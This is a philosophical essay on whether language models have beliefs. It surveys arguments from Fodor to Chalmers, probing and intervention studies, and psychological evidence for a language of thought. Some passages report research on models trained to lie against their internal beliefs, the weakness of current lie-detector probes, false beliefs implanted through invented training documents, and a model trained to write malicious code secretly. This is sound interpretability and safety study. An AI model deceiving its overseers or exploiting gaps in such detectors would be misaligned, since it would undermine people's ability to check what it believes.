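In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call it the "Just an X" fallacy to conclude that a language model has no beliefs merely because it predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is just cotton and linen and has no value. The critic needs to show that predicting text rules out having beliefs, or at least that beliefs aren't needed to explain what the model does.

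Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out two conditions under which explaining a model's output by prediction would rule out explaining it by belief. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the prediction explanation must be better. They doubt that either condition holds. We can explain a person's action by her neurons without denying that she had a reason for it. Likewise, predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small task in logic, and a model might learn to do it by reasoning. The prediction explanation also tells us little, since it fits every output equally well. It is compatible with a model that matches surface patterns and with one that keeps track of what people believe, though these would behave differently on new problems.

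This is a good reply because "predicts the next word" describes a task. It doesn't specify which algorithm performs the task or what the model's internal states represent, which are what matter to the mechanism condition. A critic who relies on this description therefore hasn't shown that step 3 is false. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training may be a complete and competing explanation when a model reports conscious experiences. The mimicry argument is also strongest for these reports.

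Critics can point to failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, she probably memorised the answers. Language models have made similar mistakes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2024, models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother had died.

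Grzankowski and colleagues compare this kind of failure in language models to a mistake that people make. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that it was Noah's ark. We don't conclude that they can't reason. Some failures also have causes that have little to do with reasoning. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three tokens and never process the letters separately. Each of these explanations is plausible, but someone who explains away every failure can't then count every success as evidence of reasoning. The fair way to test an explanation is to check whether the proposed cause predicts where else the model will fail.

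### Trusting what we seem to see

Cappelen and Dever go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They start from the observation that it understands and answers questions. On their view, something that reliably answers questions knows things, and it believes what it knows. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works. They agree with step 5 that people are black boxes too, but they conclude that ignorance of the mechanism doesn't stop us from knowing what a model believes and wants, because we find out what other people think without knowing anything about their neurons.

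They present these links as evidence, not as an account of what belief is, so they can grant that Block's look-up machine has no mind. If we find Jones holding a knife and standing over a corpse, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us doubt his guilt. Likewise, they say, an imaginary machine that talks without thinking gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT thinks.

That is fair for the look-up machine, which nobody could build. But language models did learn to talk partly by imitation, and if we found Jones on a film set, we would want to know more before calling the police. Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds, and would put the success rate well over 99 per cent. That record comes from telling people and dogs from trees and refrigerators, which don't produce fluent conversation. It is weak evidence of how well people judge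 machines trained on human conversation.

### Smaller claims

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes three attitudes to language models. On the "mindless machines" view, ascribing mental states to them is false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, the ascriptions are false but useful, like talk about characters in a novel. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, models may have belief-like and desire-like states to a limited degree.

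Shevlin finds the roleplay view incomplete because a role normally has someone playing it, and the view doesn't explain what the player is in a model's case. He also distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, whose application depends on how a system works, from "shallow" ones, whose application depends on it less, and he counts belief and desire as shallow. If he is right, step 1 is much weaker for belief than for a deep concept. But that classification is what Fodor and Schwitzgebel disagree about, so it can't settle their dispute.

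Grzankowski and colleagues, who include Shevlin, defend a similar position they call *modest inflationism*. They think our readiness to ascribe beliefs to language models is some evidence that the ascriptions are right, though other evidence could overturn it. They also propose a minimal kind of belief, "F-belief", named after Fodor. A system has an F-belief if it has an internal state with content that can be true or false and the effects that folk psychology attributes to beliefs. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but they argue that an F-belief would still be a genuine mental state. An F-belief doesn't require neurons, consciousness or a language of thought. A conversation with a model can provide evidence for or against an F-belief, but finding the internal state requires looking inside the model.

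## Evidence from inside language models

A researcher who has a language model's weights can look at everything the model computes, whereas nobody can open the chess player's sealed case. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that she can inspect the model's internal states, change any part of them, and start every test from exactly the same state. No psychologist can do this with a person. But the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes a text, aren't labelled, so she has to decide what a belief would look like before she can find one.

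### Agents that write things down

In a *language agent*, the candidates for beliefs are in plain English. Such an agent is a language model with a program around it that stores text and passes it back to the model when needed. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, uses the example of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program adds sentences about the agent's observations to a "memory stream". The language model rates the importance of these memories, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The conclusions and the plan also go into the memory stream.

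One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that such agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. The stored sentences can be true or false, they help cause what the agent does, and we can predict the agent by reasoning from them as we would with a person. They conclude that the agents even have a language of thought, which is English. (They accept that a theory that defines belief by the workings of the human mind may exclude the agents.)

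One could object that the memory stream is only a notebook. If a woman writes "party on the 14th" in her diary, the entry may lead her to order flowers the next morning, but only because reading it makes her think of the party. For Fodor, the tokenings that explain her action occur in her head. Similarly, the program passes stored sentences to the language model, and the model produces a plan. Fodor wanted to explain such steps by a process that operates on the form of the sentences, but nobody has described the process inside the model.

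Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the agent is the whole system, and they compare the language model to its cerebral cortex. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with a diary, because the agent, unlike the woman, can't remember the party from one day to the next without the written record. So the sentences are plausibly stored states of the agent, and they meet Fodor's loose list of essential properties. They don't yet provide his causal sequence of tokenings, because the steps between one sentence and the next are missing.

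Desires are harder to identify than beliefs. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for an agent's desire is a stored sentence of the form "You desire that…". But in Fodor's theory, a sentence is a desire because of how the system uses it, whether or not it contains the word "desire". A sentence that tells the agent what it desires looks more like a belief about a desire. The program does give goals a special role by entering them into the planning stage, but the language model still has to treat them as something to bring about. We have to look inside the model to find out whether it does.

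### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal pattern that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable. They propose four conditions, and the better a pattern meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief:

- *Accuracy*: the pattern should mostly mark truths as true, at least on simple matters that the model had every chance to learn. It would fail if it marked "Penguins can fly" as true as often as "Paris is the capital of France".
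- *Coherence*: the pattern should treat related sentences consistently. It would fail if it marked both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.
- *Uniformity*: the same pattern should work for different subjects. It would fail if it worked for the sizes of numbers and not for the locations of cities.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the pattern in producing its text. Suppose a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher changes the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model recommends the umbrella as confidently as before, the pattern apparently plays no part in its answer.

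Some of these conditions depend on what researchers can measure. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. A model that had read only false textbooks would fail the accuracy condition, though its beliefs might be reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this condition with Davidson's principle of charity, which says that an interpreter must start by assuming her subject is right about most things. They also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't identify them from a single pattern.

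The four conditions are therefore better as a guide to measurement than as a version of step 1, the mechanism condition. Whether a machine believes something shouldn't depend on how easily we can read its states. The *use* condition comes closest to step 1, because it requires the state to help produce the behaviour.

### Reading a state and changing it

A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to extract information from a model's activations. To make one for truth, they give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false and record its activations at one layer, or stage of processing. Each record is a list of numbers, *h*. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

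probability that the sentence is true = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe classifies most of the sentences correctly, and researchers then test it on new ones. The probe receives only the activations, so its success shows that they carry information that correlates with truth.

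In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on their own test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed in *Still no lie detector for language models* that these sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original data. Burns and colleagues tried to find the pattern for truth by using coherence, but their probe was also unreliable with negations. A probe could also be coherent by tracking something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe.

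Those results count against particular probes, but a model might still represent truth in some way the probes missed. A successful probe can also mislead. If it is complicated enough, it may compute much of the answer itself, so researchers cited in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommend judging a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. Researchers can also train a similar probe on a network with random weights. If it does as well there, the original probe's accuracy is no evidence of anything the model learned. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which studies geometric drawings, uses this control and one with shuffled labels.

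Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers make an *intervention*, changing some activations and observing the effect. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to tell from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The chess player would like an engineer to run this kind of test on her opponent. If the knight no longer retreated once the engineer altered the state that seems to register the threat to the queen, that state would be a cause of the retreat.

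Researchers can also edit what a model has stored. Meng and colleagues found that activity in a middle layer was especially important when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They adjusted that layer so the model said "Rome" instead. The edited model also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit had changed more than one phrase. But we would expect someone who believed that the tower was in Rome to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and the edited model didn't.

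More recently, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) got better results in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, which tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They found that large models are highly sensitive to truth, and that pushing the models' activations in the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across topics, which is some evidence of uniformity.

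Language models also appear to represent more than the next word. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests ordinary language models on sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each of which passes through hidden states. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states after seeing the symbols so far. Linear probes recovered it from the models' activations better than one would expect if the models represented only the probabilities of the next symbol. This is a problem for critics who say that a model can predict text without representing anything behind it. But "belief state" is a technical term, and a weather computer could have one without believing anything in the everyday sense.

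The hardest test for a belief probe is a model whose output contradicts its beliefs, because a probe that only detects the upcoming output will get the belief wrong. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models. He checked their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning and showing that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. When a prompt had led models to lie, two activation probes did better with more capable models, but both did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of evidence to decide what the models believed. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about models' beliefs.

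Probes now find states that come fairly close to meeting the four conditions, but the probes are least reliable when we most want to check a model's statements.

### From Dallas to Austin

Fodor's theory is about how one thought leads to another, but so far we have looked at internal states one at a time. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Or it may have taken two steps. In the first, a representation of Dallas causes a representation of Texas, which is in neither the question nor the answer. In the second, the representation of Texas, together with the request for a capital, causes the answer.

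Researchers could distinguish these explanations by replacing the pattern for Texas with the pattern for California and leaving everything else alone. A model that relied on the direct association would still output "Austin", but one that had taken the two steps should output "Sacramento". The second result would give us a good candidate for a causal sequence of tokenings, because a state that stands for Texas would have occurred between the question and the answer, and replacing it would have changed the answer in the way its content suggests.

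This still wouldn't show that the model *believes* that Dallas is in Texas. It may have a state for Dallas that tends to trigger a state for Texas, without any state that represents the proposition connecting them. Someone who has heard the three names together often enough might think of Dallas, then Texas, then Austin without reasoning. Fodor made the same objection to explaining thought by association. The sequence is even weaker evidence about desire. A model writing lines for a character who always gets geography wrong might go through the same steps to avoid saying "Austin".

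Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way of finding and replacing such unspoken steps. Their *Jacobian lens* measures which words an activation disposes the model to say. A small change to the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. Gurnee and his colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, averaged this effect over a thousand sample texts, which gave them a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. They then read an activation *h* as follows:

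lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

*W* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, even if it outputs none of them this time.

In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model just counted to five. As it did, the lens picked up *halfway* and *done*, which appear in neither the request nor the reply, and words such as *thoughts* and *consciousness*.

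Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few of these word-like patterns are strongly active at a time. When they suppressed the patterns, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled to do more complex reasoning without writing down the steps. The researchers compare the patterns to a *global workspace*, which in one theory of the human brain is a shared store that makes a small amount of information available for reasoning and speech. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the findings with the team and published a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

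These patterns are the closest thing to Fodor's inner symbols that anyone has found in a language model. They stand for things, many processes in the model can use them, and removing them impairs its reasoning. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the workspace only approximately. It also produces a list of words, whereas Fodor's theory requires something that works like a sentence.

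### Beliefs that researchers put there

Another way to study belief is to try to give a model a false one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince a language model of 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the parts of the model that store the fact, and training the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presupposed the claim.

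They then measured *belief depth*. A deep belief affects related tasks, survives challenges, and has an internal representation that resembles those of the model's genuine knowledge. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the belief, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue with it.

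Editing the stored fact worked badly. Prompting made the model use the false claim in related tasks, but the model often gave the claim up under pressure. Training on invented documents worked much better for most claims, and the model sometimes defended the false claim with details from the documents. This training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

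That model is much like Schwitzgebel's Ellen, who sincerely states a rule of Spanish grammar but breaks it when she speaks. A follower of Fodor will still want to know which law the model stores as a belief.

A follower of Fodor can't get a simple answer from the internal measurements. An ordinary truth probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the correct ones as false, both after prompting and after training on documents. So for the claims in the prompt, the probe indicated a belief that the model often abandoned in an argument. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by training on documents.

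As Slocum and colleagues point out, a probe's ability to distinguish the two doesn't show that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and this may have left a trace in the model. A person can likewise remember learning something from an odd source and still believe it. But Slocum and colleagues also found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims much as it represents suppositions, in which case it represents them without believing them.

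In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims and tested it with new ones. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 claims. The model was still easier to talk out of a claim than models trained only on documents about that claim.

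They also used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as *false* and *wrong* appeared in the model's activations as it answered. In the original model, these words were common when the claim in the prompt was false. In the trained model, they were hardly more common for false claims than for true ones. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the claim as false, though it might have been treating the claim as a pretence. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model playing a character could register its own replies as *fictional*, which a count of words like *false* could miss.

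Sutradhar and Roger define "believes" as "behaves as if it believes". They rewarded one version of the model for using the claims without mentioning the prompt, and warn that this makes their behavioural tests less trustworthy. The reward selected for the outward signs of belief, much as birds that avoid wasps select for harmless striped flies.

### From concepts to attitudes

Suppose the lens finds *queen*, *lose* and *knight* in a chess-playing model just before the model moves its knight back. These words fit the player's explanation that the model wants to protect its queen, but they would also be active if it expected to lose the queen whatever it did, or if it were considering a sacrifice. Chalmers makes the same point about a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, which may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

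He sets researchers the goal of *thought logging*, building a system that continuously lists another system's main propositional attitudes. In his example, a log of a chess program would record the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The player could learn from that log whether her remark about the knight was right.

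To build one, researchers first have to get from concepts to propositions. Feng and colleagues made some progress with small invented worlds. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked with which country. Together, the probes could identify the proposition "Greg lives in Italy" and, within that narrow set of possibilities, distinguish it from a state in which *Greg* and *Italy* are merely both active.

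Showing that a model has attitudes toward propositions, especially desires, is harder than showing that it represents them. To train a truth probe, researchers need sentences that they already know to be true or false. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need cases in which they already knew what the model wanted, which is what they hoped to find out. They could tell the model to pursue a goal, but the probe might only detect which instruction the model had received.

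*Sparse autoencoders* are networks that break activations down into many separate features, so researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for. Researchers have used them to find millions of features in one Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers doubts that all of them are concepts, let alone attitudes. A feature for sycophancy is active when the model flatters someone, but one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery or the goal of flattering anyone.

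Gurnee and colleagues provide the closest thing to evidence about goals. Using the lens, they found *secretly* and *trick* in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Patterns for words such as *honest* became active, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. So a representation of honesty was helping to improve the model's behaviour. The model may have wanted to be honest, or it may have represented honesty as what the situation called for, like an employee following a rule she doesn't care about. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the model does when honesty conflicts with other things it seems to pursue.

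### Is labelling a state already interpretation?

A follower of Dennett may think that all of this evidence still depends on interpretation. The researcher decides which sentences to use and which of them are true. When she finds a pattern that correlates with truth and affects the output, she also decides to call it a belief rather than, say, an estimate of what a careful writer would assert. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue, is about the difficulty of naming such states. The speaker proposes "belief-like", and the audience asks what that means. The speaker then tries "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations", and someone objects to the word "representation".

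Chalmers agrees that researchers are interpreting. In his view, they have to work out a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and desires, from its computations and surroundings, which he describes as a new version of Lewis's problem about Karl. They need a theory of what gives internal states their content. Most theories explain content by the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both, but Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that we need some standard of what a rational agent would believe, to rule out bizarre interpretations. Herrmann and Levinstein apply two such standards, accuracy and coherence, to a model's activations.

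*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis: We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts* (2026) challenges the labels more directly. It connects probe scores with the answers a model then produces.

But a label can be an interpretation and still turn out to be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to some sentences and showed that one pattern didn't deserve the label "truth". The label in the Othello study would also have been wrong if the network had gone on playing as if the tile were black. Doctors interpret X-rays too, and we still think there is a fact about whether the bone is broken. The comparison is imperfect, because a surgeon can check the bone, but we have no agreed way to check for a belief apart from more evidence of the same kinds.

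Two researchers could therefore agree about every activation and every intervention so far and still disagree about whether the model believes that Dallas is in Texas. Chalmers would say that their dispute is at least partly verbal, since he thinks there are several notions of belief. But they also disagree about how the model will behave if only one of them expects the same internal state to guide it when it plans a road trip, corrects a map or argues with someone who puts Dallas in Oklahoma. They can settle that part by testing the model on those tasks.

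## Evidence about the human mechanism

The two researchers who disagree about the model presumably agree that they themselves believe Dallas is in Texas, though neither has measured anything in the other's head. People have attributed beliefs and desires to one another for thousands of years without knowing how the brain works. Aristotle wrote at length about what people want and believe, yet he thought the brain cooled the blood. If not knowing the mechanism leaves the chess player's remark about her computer unconfirmed, it also left everything Aristotle said about what his friends wanted unconfirmed.

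The case for treating people and machines alike can support opposite conclusions. Step 6 of the argument is that ascriptions of belief and desire to people are doubtful too, whereas Cappelen and Dever conclude that ignorance of the mechanism was never an obstacle. Anyone who wants to ascribe beliefs to people but not to machines has to find a relevant difference between them. Three obvious candidates are that people are built alike, that they can introspect, and that psychologists have studied them for over a century.

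### Being built alike

Suppose the player knows that her own beliefs and desires meet the mechanism condition. Her neighbour has the same organs and grew from an embryo in the same way, so his behaviour probably comes from the same kind of mechanism.

This generalises from a single case, which philosophers have long complained about, but one case can be enough when the others were produced in the same way. Someone who opens one wristwatch and finds a quartz crystal can be fairly sure that the other watches in the batch contain one too.

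But the player hasn't opened any of the watches. If she thinks the probability that her own mechanism is of the right kind is one half, and is certain that her neighbour's is the same, she should give one half to his as well. Their similarity lets her be as confident about his mechanism as she is about her own, but it isn't evidence that either is of the right kind.

Because people are so alike, an experiment on a few dozen volunteers can be evidence about nearly everyone. A study of one language model is weaker evidence about a model with a different design. But copies of a single model have exactly the same weights, which makes them more alike than any two people. So this difference between people and models matters only if we already know something about how at least one person works.

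### Introspection

The player might try to supply the missing premise by introspection. She knows without a brain scan that she wants to win. If the mechanism condition is correct, it follows that she has the right mechanism. Similarly, someone who knows that her glass contains water can infer, without testing it, that it contains H₂O.

This reasoning is valid, but a defender of step 6 will ask how the player knows that she wants to win, if wanting requires a particular mechanism. Block's look-up machine would also say that it wanted to win, if Aunt Bertha would say so. The player doesn't just say that she wants to win, but also feels confident that she does. Her confidence supports the conclusion only if someone with the wrong mechanism would be unlikely to feel equally confident, and she can't find that out by introspection.

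There is also evidence that people are often wrong about the causes of their behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described several experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen for the knit or the workmanship. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had affected them, nearly everyone said it had not.

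Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this reading of the experiment in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). The shoppers probably examined the stockings one at a time, from left to right. A shopper who preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before would tend to choose the last pair. Position would then have affected her choice only through the order in which she compared the stockings, and she would have been right to say she was judging their quality.

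Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had made a more general criticism in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that the accuracy of a report depends on what people report and when. Someone can accurately report her thoughts while she solves a problem, even if her later explanations of why she did something are inaccurate.

These criticisms defend reports of passing thoughts better than they defend explanations. *Against dispositionalism* describes an experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs for no purpose, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. According to the usual explanation, a dollar was too little to justify a lie, so these people came to believe that they hadn't lied. They were not aware of reasoning in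 this way.

If that explanation is right, the experiment shows a limit of introspection, but it also supports the idea that beliefs have effects, because the participants' belief that they were decent people helped to change what they believed about the task.

So people may not explain their choices much more accurately than the language models that relied on a hint without mentioning it. We can't treat an explanation from either as a record of how they chose.

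Even perfect introspection wouldn't reveal everything a strong mechanism condition requires. Ruth can notice that she is thinking about the rain, but not whether her thought has the form of a sentence or a map, or whether the same symbol would occur in a wish for rain.

### What psychologists have found

Block considered a critic who asks how he can be so sure that people don't work like his look-up machine. He found it hard to take the question seriously. Readers will think of replies to his arguments, he said, and it would be absurd to suppose that someone had long ago recorded his words together with a reply and put both into their brains. He added that any issue of a cognitive psychology journal contains experiments on how people process information. He called this evidence crude, but thought it counted overwhelmingly against the idea that people work like the machine.

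Shieber's calculation further strengthens the answer, since a human brain couldn't store a list too large for the universe. But ruling out one mechanism is much easier than finding out which mechanism people have.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that psychologists have made considerable progress on the harder question, and that much of the evidence favours a language of thought. They look for six properties, which they expect to occur together:

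- *Discrete constituents*: a representation has separate parts. One can delete "pink" from "that is a pink square" and keep "square", but the part of a picture that shows the colour also shows the shape.
- *Role-filler independence*: a part stays the same whatever its role. "John" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- *Predicate–argument structure*: the parts combine into something true or false, as "John" and "smokes" do.
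- *Logical operators*: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- *Inferential promiscuity*: the representations are available for automatic inference that doesn't rely on a natural language such as English.
- *Abstract content*: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

A format can count as a language of thought without having all six properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also accept that the mind uses pictures, associations and other formats. They look at vision, infants, animals and quick intuitive judgements rather than relying on careful reasoning in words, where language-like structure would be least surprising.

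One example is an experiment by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham on *implicit attitudes*, the quick evaluations that psychologists usually measure with a timed sorting task. Many psychologists have thought that these attitudes are just associations, so that someone who often encounters a name alongside unpleasant words comes to dislike it. Participants read, for example, that a green circle would mean an invented person called Ibbonif was trustworthy and a purple pentagon would mean he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes.

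The name Ibbonif appeared with one good word and one bad word, so an associative process should have left people neutral about him. Instead, their implicit attitudes depended on which shape they had seen. Those who saw the purple pentagon came to dislike Ibbonif and the invented group he belonged to.

In another version, participants read that a green circle would mean that Ibbonif was malicious, and then saw an orange square, from which nothing follows about Ibbonif. Kurdi and Dunham had separately tested which participants were prone to the common fallacy of inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". Participants who committed the fallacy on that test also formed a negative implicit attitude to Ibbonif, while those who rejected it formed no attitude.

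These results are hard to explain by how often a name occurs with a bad word. But the participants read the premises in English, so they may have drawn the conclusion consciously and then stored a simple association between Ibbonif and malice. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning affects implicit attitudes, but weaker evidence that those attitudes are stored as sentences.

Experiments on animals and young children avoid this problem. In the simplest version, a researcher hides a reward in one of two cups, A and B, and then shows that A is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, then choose B. They might be reasoning "A or B, not A, so B". But Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that the subjects could instead have two unconnected thoughts, that the reward may be in A and that it may be in B, and drop the first when they see that A is empty.

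Mody and Carey therefore used four cups in two pairs, with one reward hidden in each pair. Once the researcher showed that one cup was empty, the other cup in that pair had to contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair only might. A child who thought "maybe" about each cup separately would have no reason to prefer the certain cup to the other two. Three- and five-year-olds tended to choose it, but two-and-a-half-year-olds didn't. In a modified version, a grey parrot called Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial, whereas by guessing he would have been right on one trial in three.

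Carey doubts that the younger children and the baboons that have taken such tests use logical symbols. She suggests that they imagine one possible arrangement at a time. A child who pictures the second reward in a particular cup would see two equally good choices, and would about half the time pick the cup that is certain to hold a reward. These children and baboons choose that cup at roughly that rate.

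Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that Griffin was right much more than half the time. They also cite a less demanding test in which children chose between two gumball machines, one that might give the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to. Three-year-olds picked the right machine about 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that children did worse in the cup task because they had trouble keeping track of hidden rewards. But a child could choose the right machine just by noticing that it contained only the gumballs she wanted, without representing "or". Both sides regard the question about young children and animals as open.

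### From representations to beliefs

An experiment can show that people use structured representations without showing that beliefs are such representations. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum tried to argue from the first conclusion to the second. Their example is a study in which people sorted playing cards. Some had to pick out the spades and clubs, and others the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but the second group was slower and made more mistakes.

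Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by what the sorters believed their task was. A sorter who represents the task as SPADES AND CLUBS can match a card to it directly, while one who represents it as NON-DIAMONDS AND NON-HEARTS first has to convert "spade" into those terms. A dispositionalist can say that the two beliefs involve different dispositions, one to sort quickly and the other slowly, but then has to explain where these dispositions come from.

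They support this with a dilemma. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, a disposition to sort cards doesn't produce any sorting without some mental event. If that event is the activation of a representation, the representation causes the sorting, and they see no reason to say that the belief is anything else. If it isn't, the dispositionalist needs another explanation of how beliefs cause behaviour, and they don't think he has one.

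A dispositionalist could agree that representations cause the sorting and still deny that believing consists in having them. Fragile things have many different structures, and we can learn how glass breaks without concluding that only glass is fragile. The dilemma therefore doesn't establish step 1. But the card study still counts against step 5, because it is evidence about how people process information, whatever we count as a belief.

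An experiment on unconscious inference also counts against step 5. Participants read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A "3" flashed too briefly for them to notice sped up their responses to "8", but an unnoticed "8" didn't speed up their responses to "3". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as a sign that people automatically apply a rule of logic to the form of what they have read.

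Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people keep beliefs in separate stores, which may contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street and a nearby railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. When someone's stores contradict each other, there may be no straightforward answer to whether she believes something. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore expect ordinary yes-or-no ascriptions of belief to fail in a wide range of cases. On their view, the best evidence that people have real beliefs is also evidence that others are often wrong about what those beliefs are.

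### Replies to the evidence

In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan doubts that logical symbols are as basic to thought as this evidence suggests. He argues that if they underlay much of perception and reasoning, people shouldn't find it so hard to reason by rules. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that people make systematic mistakes, but attribute them to how the mind stores and uses beliefs, not to the format of the beliefs.

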